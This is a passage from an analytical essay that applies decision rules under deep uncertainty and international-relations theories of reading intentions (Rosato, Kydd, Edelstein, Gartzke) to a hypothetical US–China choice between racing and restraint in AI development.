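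- *Minimax regret*: choose the act with the lowest max [*w*\*(*s*) − *w*(*a*, *s*)], where *w*\*(*s*) is the value of the best available act in state *s*.

America's lowest payoff is 4 if it races and 0 if it holds back, so racing is the maximin choice. Regret is the gap between America's payoff and the best it could have got given China's choice. Holding back has a regret of 4 if China races, and racing has a regret of 5 if China holds back. Holding back therefore has the smaller maximum regret, which makes it the minimax regret choice.

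The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in 1950. Savage found it too pessimistic and suggested minimax regret in a review of Wald's book. To see why, we can add a third state in which a rogue AI ruins both countries, leaving America with −100 if it raced and −99.9 if it didn't. Maximin would now favor restraint, only because restraint gains a tenth of a point in a disaster that America could do almost nothing about. The disaster wouldn't affect the choice under minimax regret, because neither act does much better than the other in it. Climate economists have the same complaint about maximin, and *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes it as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. According to Dominitz and Manski, though, decision theory doesn't rank any of the three rules above the others.

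### An option that nobody chooses

Minimax regret has a stranger problem. Suppose an official points out that America could also sabotage Chinese data centres. Sabotage would be worth 6 if China was racing and −5 if it was holding back, because America would then have attacked a country that was keeping the peace.

| | China races | China holds back | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 4 | 5 | 5 |
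| Restraint | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Sabotage | 6 | −5 | 15 |

Sabotage has by far the largest regret, so the rule rejects it. But having the option raises the best America can do if China races from 4 to 6, which raises the largest regret of restraint from 4 to 6. Racing's largest regret is still 5, so minimax regret switches from restraint to racing, even though nobody has learned anything new about China.

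Racing is still the maximin choice. The act with the highest expected value is also the same as before, unless *p* is below 1/6, in which case it is sabotage.

Economists say that minimax regret violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding an option shouldn't change a choice unless the new option is the one chosen. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that if an act is uniquely best in at least one scenario, somebody can always design an extra option that makes that act the minimax-regret choice. They worry that firms bidding for public projects could exploit this, but an official who wanted an AI race could too, by adding sabotage to the options in a briefing paper.

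Minimax regret can be defended. The economist Jörg Stoye derived it from axioms that include a weaker form of the principle, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) also adopts. Under the weaker form, roughly, adding an option that isn't strictly best in any state can't change the choice unless that option is itself chosen. Adding sabotage can still change the choice, because sabotage is the best act if China races. And a government that voters will judge by what it could have done may reasonably care about options it turned down. Still, it is hard to explain to a president why the case for restraint depends on whether sabotage is among the options considered.

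Anderson and Zachary also show that the menu problem has no easy fix. Suppose a rule compares acts by a continuous, non-decreasing function of their regrets, and adding or changing a third option never reverses the comparison of the other two. The rule then amounts to maximising expected value for some set of probabilities, so a strategist who gave up on probabilities and fixed the problem this way would be using them again.

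### What a range from 0.3 to 0.6 leaves undecided

Maximin and minimax regret make no use of what an analyst knows about how likely the states are. Most sceptics about Chinese intentions know something about this, and might be willing to say that *p* is between 0.3 and 0.6 but not where in between. For those values of *p*, racing is worth between 4.3 and 4.6 and restraint between 3 and 6, with racing better when *p* is near 0.3 and restraint better when it is near 0.6.

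*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls it "objectively rational" to choose one act over another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set. By that standard, neither racing nor restraint beats the other. The standard does rule out sabotage, which is worth 2.7 at most and does worse than racing at every probability in the range, but it leaves open the choice that people actually disagree about. The *maximality rule*, which Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* applies to deep uncertainty, permits any act that no other act beats under every probability. It therefore permits both racing and restraint, so hawks and doves could both say that they were following it.

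Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a way to finish the job in 1989. Their rule, *maxmin expected utility*, tells people to work out the expected value of each act under every probability in the set *C* and choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest:

choose *a* to maximise min over *P* in *C* of E*ₚ*[*w*(*a*)]

The lowest expected value is 4.3 for racing and 3 for restraint, so under this rule America should race. A theorem much like Savage's supports the rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler start from axioms about choice, including one that somebody who is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. They prove that anybody who follows the axioms acts as if they had a set of probabilities and judged each act by its lowest expected value across the set. Bayesians therefore can't claim to be the only people with consistent principles, though Gilboa and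 Schmeidler had to weaken the usual axiom limiting how preferences between two gambles can change when both are mixed with a third.

In this example, both acts are worth more when *p* is higher, so only the lower end of the range matters. An analyst with a range from 0.3 to 0.6 and one with a range from 0.3 to 0.95 would both race.

Minimax regret can also be applied to the range by treating each value of *p* as a state. Racing falls 1.4 short of restraint at 0.6, and restraint falls 1.3 short of racing at 0.3, so the rule narrowly picks restraint. Sabotage no longer matters, because it isn't the best act anywhere in the range. But Anderson and Zachary use a slightly different formula, which calculates the regrets for each outcome and then averages them. That formula picks restraint from the original menu, but racing once sabotage is added. So people who agree on the payoffs and the range,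 and who all use minimax regret, can still choose different policies if they calculate regret differently.

### Aiming for good enough

The Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed *info-gap theory*, which starts from what the decision maker needs. In *Uncertainty and Deterrence* (2016), he recommends *robust satisficing*: set a minimum acceptable outcome, then choose the act that will achieve it over the widest range of error in one's best estimate. To apply this to the example, suppose America's best estimate of *p* is 0.5. If *r* is the lowest expected value it will accept, the robustness of an act is

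*h*(*a*, *r*) = the largest *h* for which act *a* is worth at least *r* at every *p* within *h* of 0.5

If America needs an outcome worth at least 4, it should race, because racing achieves that whatever *p* turns out to be, while restraint achieves it only if *p* is at least 0.4 and so tolerates an error of 0.1. If America needs at least 4.8, racing falls short even if the estimate is right, because its value is then only 4.5. Restraint succeeds but tolerates an error of only 0.02. The choice switches from racing to restraint when the requirement passes about 4.44, so a government should race if it can accept a modest outcome and hold back if it needs a very good one.

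Ben-Haim calls such a choice an innovation dilemma, because one option looks better but is much more uncertain, like a promising new technology. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), he concludes that the right choice depends on what you need. But officials who can't agree on the probability that China will hold back may also disagree about whether America needs 4 or 4.8.

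The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich calls info-gap theory a maximin model "in disguise" in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*. He has a point, since finding the robustness of an act means checking the worst value of *p* at each distance from the estimate. Ben-Haim replies that the two rules sometimes recommend different acts. When the uncertainty is large, someone guarding against the worst outcome would race, but someone who needs 4.8 would not. Sniedovich raises a more damaging objection in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), where he compares the method to a long-established measure of how well a system withstands small changes around a given value. But Ben-Haim recommends the method for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be nowhere near the truth. Restraint is good enough for values of *p* down to 0.4, which doesn't help if *p*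 is really 0.1.

### The case for doing without a probability

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, make perhaps the clearest case against relying on a single probability. Their starting premise is that rational people should be able to justify their beliefs with evidence and reasoning, not merely keep them consistent. It seems right, and many Bayesians would accept it.

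The argument also depends on the premise that for some questions no single probability is justified. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and ask how likely it is that all cydophines are abordites. If you have no idea what the words mean, any number you give is arbitrary. They also describe an American administration that must decide whether to go to war with a country suspected of making nuclear weapons. The administration is unsure of the country's technology and intentions, and its experts disagree. They think it would be irrational for the administration to pick a probability of 90% and act as though it were known, when 20% would lead to a different decision.

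The country with the suspected weapons is a much better model for China than the cydophines are. Analysts know a lot about Chinese politics, perhaps enough to rule out a *p* of 0.01 or 0.99 even if not enough to choose between 0.3 and 0.6. Some philosophers would go further and deny that the choice between 0.3 and 0.6 is arbitrary. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes how we should settle on a probability from which probability the evidence supports. The evidence might support a precise probability that nobody has a reliable method for finding, but a government couldn't act on that probability.

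The argument's last and weakest premise is that acting on an arbitrary probability is worse than using a rule that needs none. Anderson and Zachary point out that planners who use minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. In a large class of problems where the planner sets *n* quantities, such as the capacity of *n* power lines, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer, however many the planner includes. A planner who sets a single quantity, such as how much to spend on computing power, could consider a hundred scenarios for China, and only two might determine the answer.

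Gilboa and colleagues admit that maximin, a worst-case rule, violates one of Savage's most appealing axioms, the one that most people break in Ellsberg's urn example. They think that sometimes no choice is perfectly rational, and that people then have to compromise between being consistent and being justified. Maximin is one such compromise. The other they discuss is to keep to a default unless there is a good reason to depart from it, and they take peace to be the default for a government considering war. It isn't clear what the default is for AI. Someone who favours racing can say that the companies are already racing, while someone who favours restraint can say that the default is not to build a dangerous machine that doesn't exist yet.

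Robust rules don't reliably favour peace either. Ben-Haim applies robust satisficing to Israel's decision to attack its Arab neighbours in June 1967. In his telling, not starting a war looked better on the best available information, but was more uncertain and could have turned out much worse. If so, starting the war could be the robust choice. He doesn't claim that Israeli leaders reasoned this way, only that they could have. Gilboa and colleagues, by contrast, thought uncertainty about an enemy's weapons was a reason for caution, which they took to mean not attacking.

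### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians reply, much as Friedman does, that a government that refuses to name a probability still acts as if it had one. America acts as if *p* were below 4/9 if it races and above 4/9 if it holds back. This holds even if its officials used maximin to decide and say they have no opinion about China. If they would be embarrassed to defend the view that China is unlikely to hold back, they should be uneasy about racing.

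This reply makes estimating *p* easier than sceptics suggest, because the officials only have to decide whether it is above or below 4/9. They would hold back whether *p* is 0.47 or 0.52, so they don't have to decide between those two values.

Sceptics can answer that acting as if something were true is different from believing it. Someone who follows maxmin expected utility with a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for *p* judges restraint as if *p* were 0.3 and sabotage as if it were 0.6, because those are the worst cases for each option. No single probability describes how that person thinks, even if some single value of *p* would lead to the same choice.

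Sometimes the minimax-regret choice isn't the best act under any probabilities, as Anderson and Zachary show in an example with three options. The same thing happens here if we remove the sabotage option and let America slow down without stopping, for a value of 2 if China races and 7 if China holds back. Slowing down is the minimax-regret choice because its largest regret is 3, lower than that of racing or restraint. Its expected value is 2 + 5*p*, where *p* is the probability that China holds back. That is higher than the expected value of racing only if *p* is above 0.5, and higher than that of restraint only if *p* is below 0.4. No *p* meets both conditions, so slowing down never has the highest expected value of the three.

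Bayesians can also answer this by pointing out that America could toss a coin, racing on heads and holding back on tails. That would give it an average of 2 if China races and 7.5 if China holds back. In both cases, this is at least as good as slowing down. If slowing down still seems wiser, the likely reason is that it has some advantage missing from the numbers, such as being easier to reverse, and the numbers should be changed to include it.

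Like Elga's argument for sharp credences, the Bayesian reply doesn't help anyone pick the number. If an analyst settles on 0.5 only because she must settle on something, Dominitz and Manski would call her confidence "incredible certitude", their term for strong conclusions that rest on assumptions with little support. They would call her a "nihilist" if she made the opposite mistake of ignoring credible information and treating far too many possibilities as open, for example by using maximin despite having good grounds for thinking that *p* was at least 0.5.

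### Is maxmin expected utility even cautious?

Nate Soares argues in *Knightian uncertainty* that maxmin expected utility fails to provide the caution that attracts people to it. He imagines two boxes, each with two drawers, A and B. You face one of the boxes, without knowing which, and have to choose a drawer.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (worth $3 on average) | Win $2 |
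| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (worth $5 on average) | Win $10 |

Soares expects most people to choose drawer B. But if you have Knightian uncertainty about the box and ordinary probabilities for the gambles inside it, the lowest expected value is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B. Under the rule, you would choose drawer A and lose $1,000 99% of the time, because the rule uses the worst case for which box you have but only the average for the gambles inside it.

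A Bayesian who thought Box 1 was 90% likely and cared only about average winnings would also choose drawer A. Soares answers that caution should be reflected in the values assigned to outcomes. If losing $1,000 hurts more than the occasional $99,300 helps, the loss should get a larger negative value, and drawer A is then no longer attractive. The same adjustment works for people who use maxmin expected utility. The example therefore shows that people who switch rules still have to decide how bad the bad outcomes are, not that Bayesians are more careful.

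Soares's other example is harder to answer. Suppose a tennis match is over and you think the probability that Anabel won should be either 0% or 100%, but you have no idea which. Someone who applied the rule to that range would refuse to bet on either player, even at billion-to-one odds in their favour. In the AI example, a strategist whose range for *p* ran from 0 to 1 would race even if mutual restraint were worth a billion instead of 10, because restraint would still be worth 0 if China raced. Defenders of the rule have to say that such a wide range is unreasonable, which requires them to defend some judgements about how likely things are.

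He also objects that somebody must decide which uncertainties count as Knightian and which as ordinary, and he thinks any such division is arbitrary. A strategist might treat Chinese politics as Knightian and losing control of a superintelligence as an ordinary risk with a 5% probability. Under the rule, the strategist would then plan for the worst case in Chinese politics but weight the loss of control by its probability. Another strategist could classify the two the other way round and plan for the worst case on loss of control instead.

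### Rivals who deceive and invent

Soares accepts that people should play defensively against a real adversary, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat nature as one when it has shown no ill will. A rival state does have a will, and it may hide its plans or change them to exploit an opponent's. Ben-Haim builds his defence of robust satisficing on this in *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence* (2018). He borrows an argument from the economist G. L. S. Shackle and the philosopher Karl Popper that what people do depends on what they know, and since nobody can know today what somebody will discover tomorrow, nobody can fully predict how people will behave tomorrow. Adversaries also deceive each other. Ben-Haim concludes that choosing the act with the best predicted outcome is unreliable in strategy, even when the prediction includes probabilities, because the probabilities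 are likely to be wrong.

Ben-Haim's main historical example is the Tet Offensive of 1968, in which communist forces attacked across South Vietnam during the Tet holiday. American analysts had seen unusual military preparations, but they believed the holiday was sacred to the Vietnamese and expected no attack during it. Historians knew that the Vietnamese had driven out a Chinese army during Tet in 1789. Ben-Haim thinks the analysts should have asked how much of their knowledge would have to be wrong for their assessment to change. Only their assumption about the holiday had to be wrong. Without it, the attacks in border areas could have been a way to draw American troops out of the cities, as in fact they were.

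This is good advice, although a Bayesian could follow it just as easily. An analyst who gave even a 10% probability to the assumption being wrong would have had reason to re-examine the border attacks. The analysts lacked an alternative hypothesis that they took seriously, and they could have found one without changing how they made decisions.

Ben-Haim also imagines America deciding whether to help India build up its navy or its army. Naval aid looks better for American control of the seas, but China might respond by expanding its own navy much faster. Army aid is predicted to help less, but China's response to it is less uncertain. He suggests that a robust satisficer might choose the army. So might a Bayesian who put a decent probability on a large Chinese naval response, since that risk would lower the expected value of naval aid. The example counts against relying only on a single best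 prediction, but it counts against Bayesian planning only if the probabilities for China's response are badly wrong. Robust satisficing would also do worse if planners misjudged how uncertain that response was.

No rule in this dispute can make up for an incomplete list of possibilities. In the AI example, Ben-Haim's *h* measures how far *p* can be from 0.5, but *p* concerns only whether China races or holds back. If Beijing did something else, such as giving its best model to every country, a large *h* would offer no protection.

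Worst-case reasoning makes most sense when the other side gains whatever you lose, as in poker, but adversaries can share some interests. In the AI example, restraint turns out badly for America if China races. If China also preferred that both hold back, it would have no motive to race just to hurt America.

### Positions in between

Most people who face these problems professionally use an approach between relying on a single probability and planning for the worst case. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, economists who study climate policy usually deal with deep uncertainty through *sensitivity analysis*, where they change the model or the assumptions and check whether the conclusion still holds. For the AI decision, this means trying many values of *p* and many payoffs, and varying the payoffs may be more useful.

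Suppose somebody fears that a race would end in an AI disaster and values mutual racing at 2 instead of 4. Restraint is then the better choice whenever *p* is above 2/7, or about 0.29, which covers the whole range from 0.3 to 0.6. Somebody else fears a decisive Chinese lead and values being left behind at −6 instead of 0. For them restraint is better only if *p* is above 2/3, or about 0.67, so racing is better throughout the same range. These two people disagree about what would happen to America, even though they may argue about what Beijing intends.

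*Robust Bayesian analysis* applies the same idea to priors. The analyst keeps a set of priors, updates each one with Bayes's rule and checks whether they all support the same act. Suppose the prior probabilities that China would hold back run from 0.3 to 0.6. If evidence arrives that is twice as likely if China would hold back, the range moves to between about 0.46 and 0.75. All of it is above 4/9, so analysts with any of these priors should favour restraint. If the evidence is instead twice as likely if China would race, the range falls to between about 0.18 and 0.43, and they should all favour racing. In both cases the analysts still disagree about the probability, but fairly weak evidence is enough for them to agree on the act.

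Another approach uses probabilities where they are well founded and a robust rule elsewhere. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) builds 100 climate-economy models from the published literature. It averages over the uncertain numbers inside each model, then uses minimax regret to choose a policy across the models, because experts have no strong consensus on which of them are right. Bier and Cox (2017), in *Coping with Uncertainty in Adversarial Risk Analysis*, likewise want to study terrorism with statistics when the question is whether attacks are becoming more frequent, and with methods for deep uncertainty when it is whether terrorists seek the best possible attack or one that is good enough. An analyst of China could use one model in which the top leader decides everything and another in which ministries bargain, estimate *p* within each,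 and keep the two estimates separate instead of averaging them.

Robust rules might also guard against overconfidence. Soares, despite his criticism, allows that maxmin expected utility may be a useful habit for people, who tend to be overconfident and forget the worst case. Ben-Haim suggests that robust choices are often good bets in the ordinary sense. He cites evidence that foraging animals and financial traders behave like robust satisficers, even though competition weeds out bad bettors in both settings.

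Anderson and Zachary use a small test to measure how much a planner loses by ignoring probabilities. They consider decisions with three options and two equally likely scenarios, with all the costs drawn at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gives an average cost of about 0.343, and minimax regret gives about 0.329. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely and minimised expected cost would average 0.325, so using minimax regret instead raises the average cost by about 1%. Real strategic choices aren't random draws, and the loss would be greater if one scenario were far more likely than the other.

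A worst-case rule also protects against errors in only one direction. In the AI example, maxmin expected utility uses the lowest *p* in the range, which protects America if its analysts tend to overrate China's willingness to hold back. If they tend to underrate it, their range is already too low, and using the lowest value makes the error worse.

### When the rules agree

If one act is better whatever the rival does, every decision rule picks it, so nobody needs to estimate what the rival will do. Suppose America valued racing at 11 if China held back, because it would then win the whole prize. Racing would then beat restraint whether or not China held back, as it does in a prisoner's dilemma. Americans who believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma don't need a view on whether China's intentions are deeply uncertain, at least when choosing between these two acts.

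The rules that use a range also agree when all of it is on one side of the threshold. A range from 0.5 to 0.9 is very wide, but expected value, maxmin expected utility and minimax regret over the range all favour restraint. Only a rule that ignores the range, like plain maximin, still picks racing. With a much narrower range, from 0.43 to 0.46, the rules can disagree, but America's choice then hardly matters, because the wrong act would lower its expected value by less than 0.15.

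Sometimes a new option ends the dispute. Suppose America could hold back but keep chips and staff ready to resume within weeks, and this option was worth 3.5 if China raced and 9 if China held back. It would be the best act for any *p* between about 0.11 and 0.78. With a range from 0.3 to 0.6, America would choose it under expected value, maxmin expected utility and minimax regret. Under maximin, America would still race, because the worst case would be 4 instead of 3.5, and someone would have to decide whether that extra half point was worth giving up the chance of a 9.

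## Whether great powers can read each other's intentions

Governments could avoid much of the argument about decision rules if they had enough evidence to narrow their range of probabilities. Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, doubts that they can get it. He thinks great powers can rarely if ever be confident that their peers have benign intentions, so they compete for arms and allies even when nobody means harm. He set out this view, *intentions pessimism*, in an article in the winter of 2014/15, condensed it in the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015), and expanded it into a book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021).

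Rosato uses "intentions" to mean plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term. A government could secretly break an agreed pause on AI without planning to attack anybody, so his theory doesn't strictly cover that case. But most of his reasons apply equally well to a promise about computing power.

### The case for pessimism

Rosato starts with direct evidence of intentions. Only a handful of people know a government's plans for using force against a major rival, even in an open democracy. They want to keep the plans secret, face little pressure to reveal them, and can lie if asked. In the chapter *Against Optimism*, he says that other scholars have greatly exaggerated the odds of getting such evidence, which still allows that a well-placed spy may occasionally obtain it.

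Without direct evidence, a government has to rely on clues. Rosato goes through the ones that other scholars find most reassuring.

| Clue | Why it might reassure | Rosato's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | A state that only wants security has less reason to attack | It might attack a rival to make itself secure |
| Shared ideology | Similar states trust each other | Germany fought four other liberal powers in the First World War |
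| Democracy | The public dislikes war | Leaders know more than the public and can get their way |
| Arms | An aggressor wouldn't disarm or buy mainly defensive weapons | Great powers rarely cut their forces much, and they need a mix of weapons |
| Institutions | Members accept limits on force | The rules are weak, and nobody can make a great power obey them |
| Past conduct | States may do what they did before | Leaders and circumstances change |

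Many historians wouldn't call Imperial Germany liberal, and if the British didn't see it as liberal in 1914, the First World War is weak evidence about trust between states that recognise each other as alike. The objection about goals is stronger, because governments can start wars out of fear as easily as out of greed.

Rosato has a good point about weapons that can both attack and defend. Governments at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932 could not agree on which weapons were offensive and which were defensive. But his claim that great powers rarely disarm does not show that disarmament is poor evidence when it happens. Suppose 5% of benign states and only 1% of hostile ones would make deep cuts. An analyst who initially thought a state was 50% likely to be benign should raise that estimate to 83% after seeing cuts, and lower it only to 49% after seeing none.

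Rosato adds that an aggressor may act peacefully to lull its victims, and a peaceful state may act tough to deter attackers. States know this, so they discount each other's behavior as evidence of intentions.

Rosato thinks the worst problem is that intentions can change. New leaders take over, existing ones change their minds, and a new technology or a shift in power gives everyone a reason to revise their plans. He concludes that a government can't know a rival's future intentions even if it has read the current ones correctly. That is true if knowing means being certain, but current intentions are still evidence about future ones. If a benign government has a 5% chance each year of turning permanently hostile, it has a 40% chance of doing so within ten years. If we know only that the yearly chance is between 1% and 10%, the ten-year chance is between about 10% and 65%.

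### Why Britain gave way to America

Rosato tests his theory on five pairs of great powers that other scholars think trusted each other. One is Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906, a period historians call the great rapprochement. The two countries clashed over Venezuela, a canal across Central America, and Alaska's border with Canada. According to *IV. Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903*, the United States won a complete diplomatic victory each time, and the British hardly resented it. Britain then stopped competing with the United States for military position in the region. This looks like a clear case of one great power deciding that another was harmless.

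Rosato finds that leaders on each side were acutely uncertain about the other's intentions throughout these disputes, the Spanish-American War, and their dealings in the Far East. *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics* (Irfan, 2023) recounts the argument that Britain gave up its rivalry with the more distant United States because it lacked the ships and money to be strong everywhere at once, not because it trusted Washington.

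The political scientist David Edelstein interprets the same events differently in his book *Over the Horizon*. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, he agrees that Britain faced a more pressing threat from Germany, and adds that American dominance kept other European powers out of the hemisphere. But he also thinks a "race feeling", based on common ethnicity and culture, helped convince the British that American intentions were benign enough.

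Britain's withdrawal can't settle this, since both explanations predict it. They may even describe the same beliefs. Suppose a British minister put the chance of war with America at 10% and with Germany at 30%, and had enough ships to face only one of them. He would send the ships against Germany. Rosato could say the minister wasn't confident about America, and Edelstein could say he thought America benign enough.

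The last of Rosato's five cases raises the same difficulty. In *The End of the Cold War*, he argues that Washington and Moscow stayed uncertain about each other through the arms control talks of the 1980s and the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, and that the Soviet Union stopped competing because it couldn't afford to continue. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) gives more weight to Reagan's sincerity, goodwill and desire to negotiate, and says these reassured the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev could have been reassured even if the Soviet Union was also short of money.

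### Four critics

*Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) contains four scholars' criticism of Rosato's article and his reply. All four were known for theories of how states can learn about each other. Charles Glaser has argued that a state that only wants security can show this by how it arms. Andrew Kydd thinks it can do so with gestures that a hostile state would lose too much by copying. Mark Haas has argued that leaders judge how threatening a foreign power is largely by how far its ideology is from their own. John Owen has argued that liberal states tend to trust states they regard as liberal.

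Haas's and Owen's theories give little reason for optimism about the United States and China. If leaders judge intentions by ideology, an elected government and a Communist Party will suspect each other, much as Rosato expects. Glaser's and Kydd's theories are more useful here because they could apply even to governments that share no ideology.

### How a costly signal works

In Kydd's model, two governments must decide whether to cooperate, and neither knows whether the other is trustworthy. A benign government has the preferences of an assurance game, so it would rather cooperate than exploit a rival that cooperates. A hostile government has the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma, so it would rather exploit that rival. The two governments interact twice, and each learns something about the other from the first round before the second begins.

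Suppose an AI pause would eventually close ten large data centres in each country. The two governments decide at the same moment whether to close an agreed number of them, and later decide about the rest. These invented numbers show what each data centre covered by a round is worth to a government:

| | Benign | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries close theirs | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival closes | 1 | 2 |
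| Neither closes | 0 | 0 |
| Only this country closes | −2 | −2 |

Each government thinks there is a 50% chance that the other is benign. Benign governments close the agreed number in the first round, and close the rest in the second only if the other side also closed the agreed number in the first. Hostile governments always refuse in the second round, but they might cooperate in the first to win the other side's trust.

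If the first round covers five data centres, a hostile government that refuses to close them will gain 10 from a benign rival and nothing from a hostile one, an average of 5. If it closes them to appear benign, it will gain 15 from a benign rival (5 in the first round and 10 in the second) but lose 10 to a hostile one, an average of 2.5, so it will refuse. A benign government will average 5 by closing them and 2.5 by refusing, so it will close them. Any government that closes the five must therefore be benign, and if both sides do so, they can safely close the rest.

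The first step works only if it covers five or six data centres. With only three, a hostile government would have little enough to lose that it would try faking benign intentions, and a benign government won't take the risk of including seven.

When the two sides trust each other less, a smaller gesture is enough. If each puts the chance that the other is benign at 20%, the right number is two. A benign government will risk that much, but a hostile one won't, because it also expects the other side to probably exploit it. Some theorists therefore think that rational, benign states should always be able to find a suitable signal, however little they trust each other at first. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts.

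But a suitable signal doesn't always exist. Kydd's central result is that reassurance is possible if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Suppose that a hostile government values each data centre that only its rival closes at 4 instead of 2, and trust is still at 20%. The first step must now cover at least three data centres to deter faking, but a benign government will risk no more than two. AI may be like this, because a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance would sacrifice a great deal to keep its rival paused.

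People in a laboratory can also be told what every outcome is worth to the other player, while governments have to guess. When trust is at 20%, hostile governments would fake a first step that is one data centre too small, and nobody would take a step that is one too large.

### When evidence settles an argument

Real signals separate benign from hostile governments imperfectly. Suppose 80% of benign governments would close the data centres, but so would 20% of hostile ones. The likelihood ratio is then 4, and an analyst who began with a 50% probability that the government was benign should raise it to 80%. A statement of peaceful intent is much easier to make. If 90% of benign governments and 80% of hostile ones would make it, the ratio is 1.125, and the same analyst should move only to about 53%.

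In *Against Optimism*, Rosato rejects the argument that clues that mean little on their own can be reliable in combination. He seems to be wrong if the clues are independent, since twelve independent statements, each with a ratio of 1.125, would together be slightly stronger evidence than closing the data centres. But twelve speeches by officials of one government are hardly independent, because if a hostile leadership ordered the first, it probably ordered the others.

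Analysts who start far apart will come together if they see enough signals and agree on what each one is worth. Here are two analysts who both accept a ratio of 4 and treat each signal as independent of the last:

| Signals seen | Analyst who starts at 20% | Analyst who starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 90% |
| Two | 80% | 97% |
| Three | 94% | 99% |

Now suppose nobody knows how often hostile governments would fake the signal, and analysts can say only that the ratio is between 1 and 4. The probability could be anywhere from 20 to 90% after one signal, and from 20 to 99% after three. The evidence has widened the range, which was 50 points before any signal arrived. The range would be even wider if the ratio could be below 1, which would be the case if aggressors made peaceful gestures more often than peaceful states did.

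Evidence can therefore settle a disagreement about priors, but it can't settle a disagreement about what the evidence itself means.

A Bayesian might reply that one can put probabilities on the ratio too. Suppose benign governments send the signal 80% of the time, and the rate for hostile ones is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. An analyst who starts with a 50% probability that a government is benign moves to about 62% after one signal and 65% after two. The analyst has a single number at every step, but no number of signals will raise it above two thirds, because a long run of friendly gestures is what we would expect from a benign government and also from a hostile one that is good at faking. An analyst who starts at 20% can't get above 33%, and one who starts at 70% can get to 82%, so even these Bayesians will never agree. This is probably the best defence of Rosato's view that clues don't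 add up.

An analyst could estimate the ratio by counting how often past governments of each kind made such gestures, but this requires knowing which governments were hostile. Rosato points out that scholars with the documents and hindsight still argue about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or dominance.

Scholars of China have a similar argument about current evidence. In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), critics respond to an article that reads Chinese statements as a sign that Beijing's intentions have stayed the same. They argue that even if its goals are unchanged, its tolerance for risk has risen as it has grown stronger. Scobell and He (2026) complain that other scholars infer the worst intentions from China's growing capabilities. More evidence from speeches and shipbuilding won't resolve these disputes unless the two sides first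 agree on what a peaceful China would say and build.

### Distant threats and near ones

Edelstein agrees with Rosato that a rising power's long-term intentions are uncertain, but he thinks this uncertainty often leads to cooperation. An established power can confront a rising one now or wait. If the rising power stumbles or turns out to be tolerable, an early confrontation will have wasted resources and sacrificed years of profitable trade. Leaders therefore tend to deal with nearer threats first.

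In *Competition with China and the Future of the Asian International Order*, Edelstein (2019) uses this to explain why America helped China grow. For decades Washington focused on more immediate threats, while Beijing expected its best days to come later and was content to wait. Then China became more assertive in the South China Sea, and American leaders began to worry about what it would do in the long run.

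In the Takshashila Institution's summary of the theory, vague uncertainty turns into an identifiable risk when the rising power acts assertively or reacts badly to a "litmus test", a proposal that other powers make to find out what it wants. Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is different, though it sounds similar. It depends on whether people can group a case with enough similar ones, which has little to do with how far in the future it is. Insurers can estimate how many of today's thirty-year-olds will be alive in fifty years, while a crisis next week may be unlike any before it. An assertive act makes it more likely that the rising power's intentions are hostile, but it doesn't supply any similar cases.

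Edelstein's argument does not require Knightian uncertainty. Suppose that confronting a rising power now would bring a loss of 10, and that waiting would bring no loss if the power proved benign and a later loss of 30 if it proved hostile. Leaders who care about future losses as much as present ones should confront it now if the chance of hostility is above one in three. Leaders who give future losses half as much weight should wait unless the chance is above two in three. At 50%, the first group would confront the power and the second would wait, even though they agree about the rival.

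Albert Wolf notes in a Modern War Institute review that Edelstein doesn't explain how to measure how far ahead leaders look. This is a serious gap because if we infer leaders' short-sightedness from their cooperation with a rising power, we can't then use it to explain that cooperation.

Edelstein admits that litmus tests can mislead. A state that suspects a test will behave well, and one that doesn't notice the test may see little downside to aggression. He says that in the early Cold War, Washington misread Soviet attempts to gain security as aggression. A litmus test has the same weakness as Rosato's other clues, since nobody can be sure how often a benign state would fail it.

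### Wars that nobody could have predicted

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that neither scholars nor the governments involved can know in advance what finally decides between war and peace. He starts from Fearon's bargaining theory, in which war is expensive, so two governments that knew how a war would end would do better to agree on that result without fighting. In this theory, governments fight because each hides how much it is willing to suffer and has a reason to bluff about it.

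Gartzke illustrates this with two states dividing $100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war. War would cost state A $20, so fighting is worth $30 to A on average. State B's cost is secret, and A knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40. B will fight if A offers it less than $50 minus that cost.

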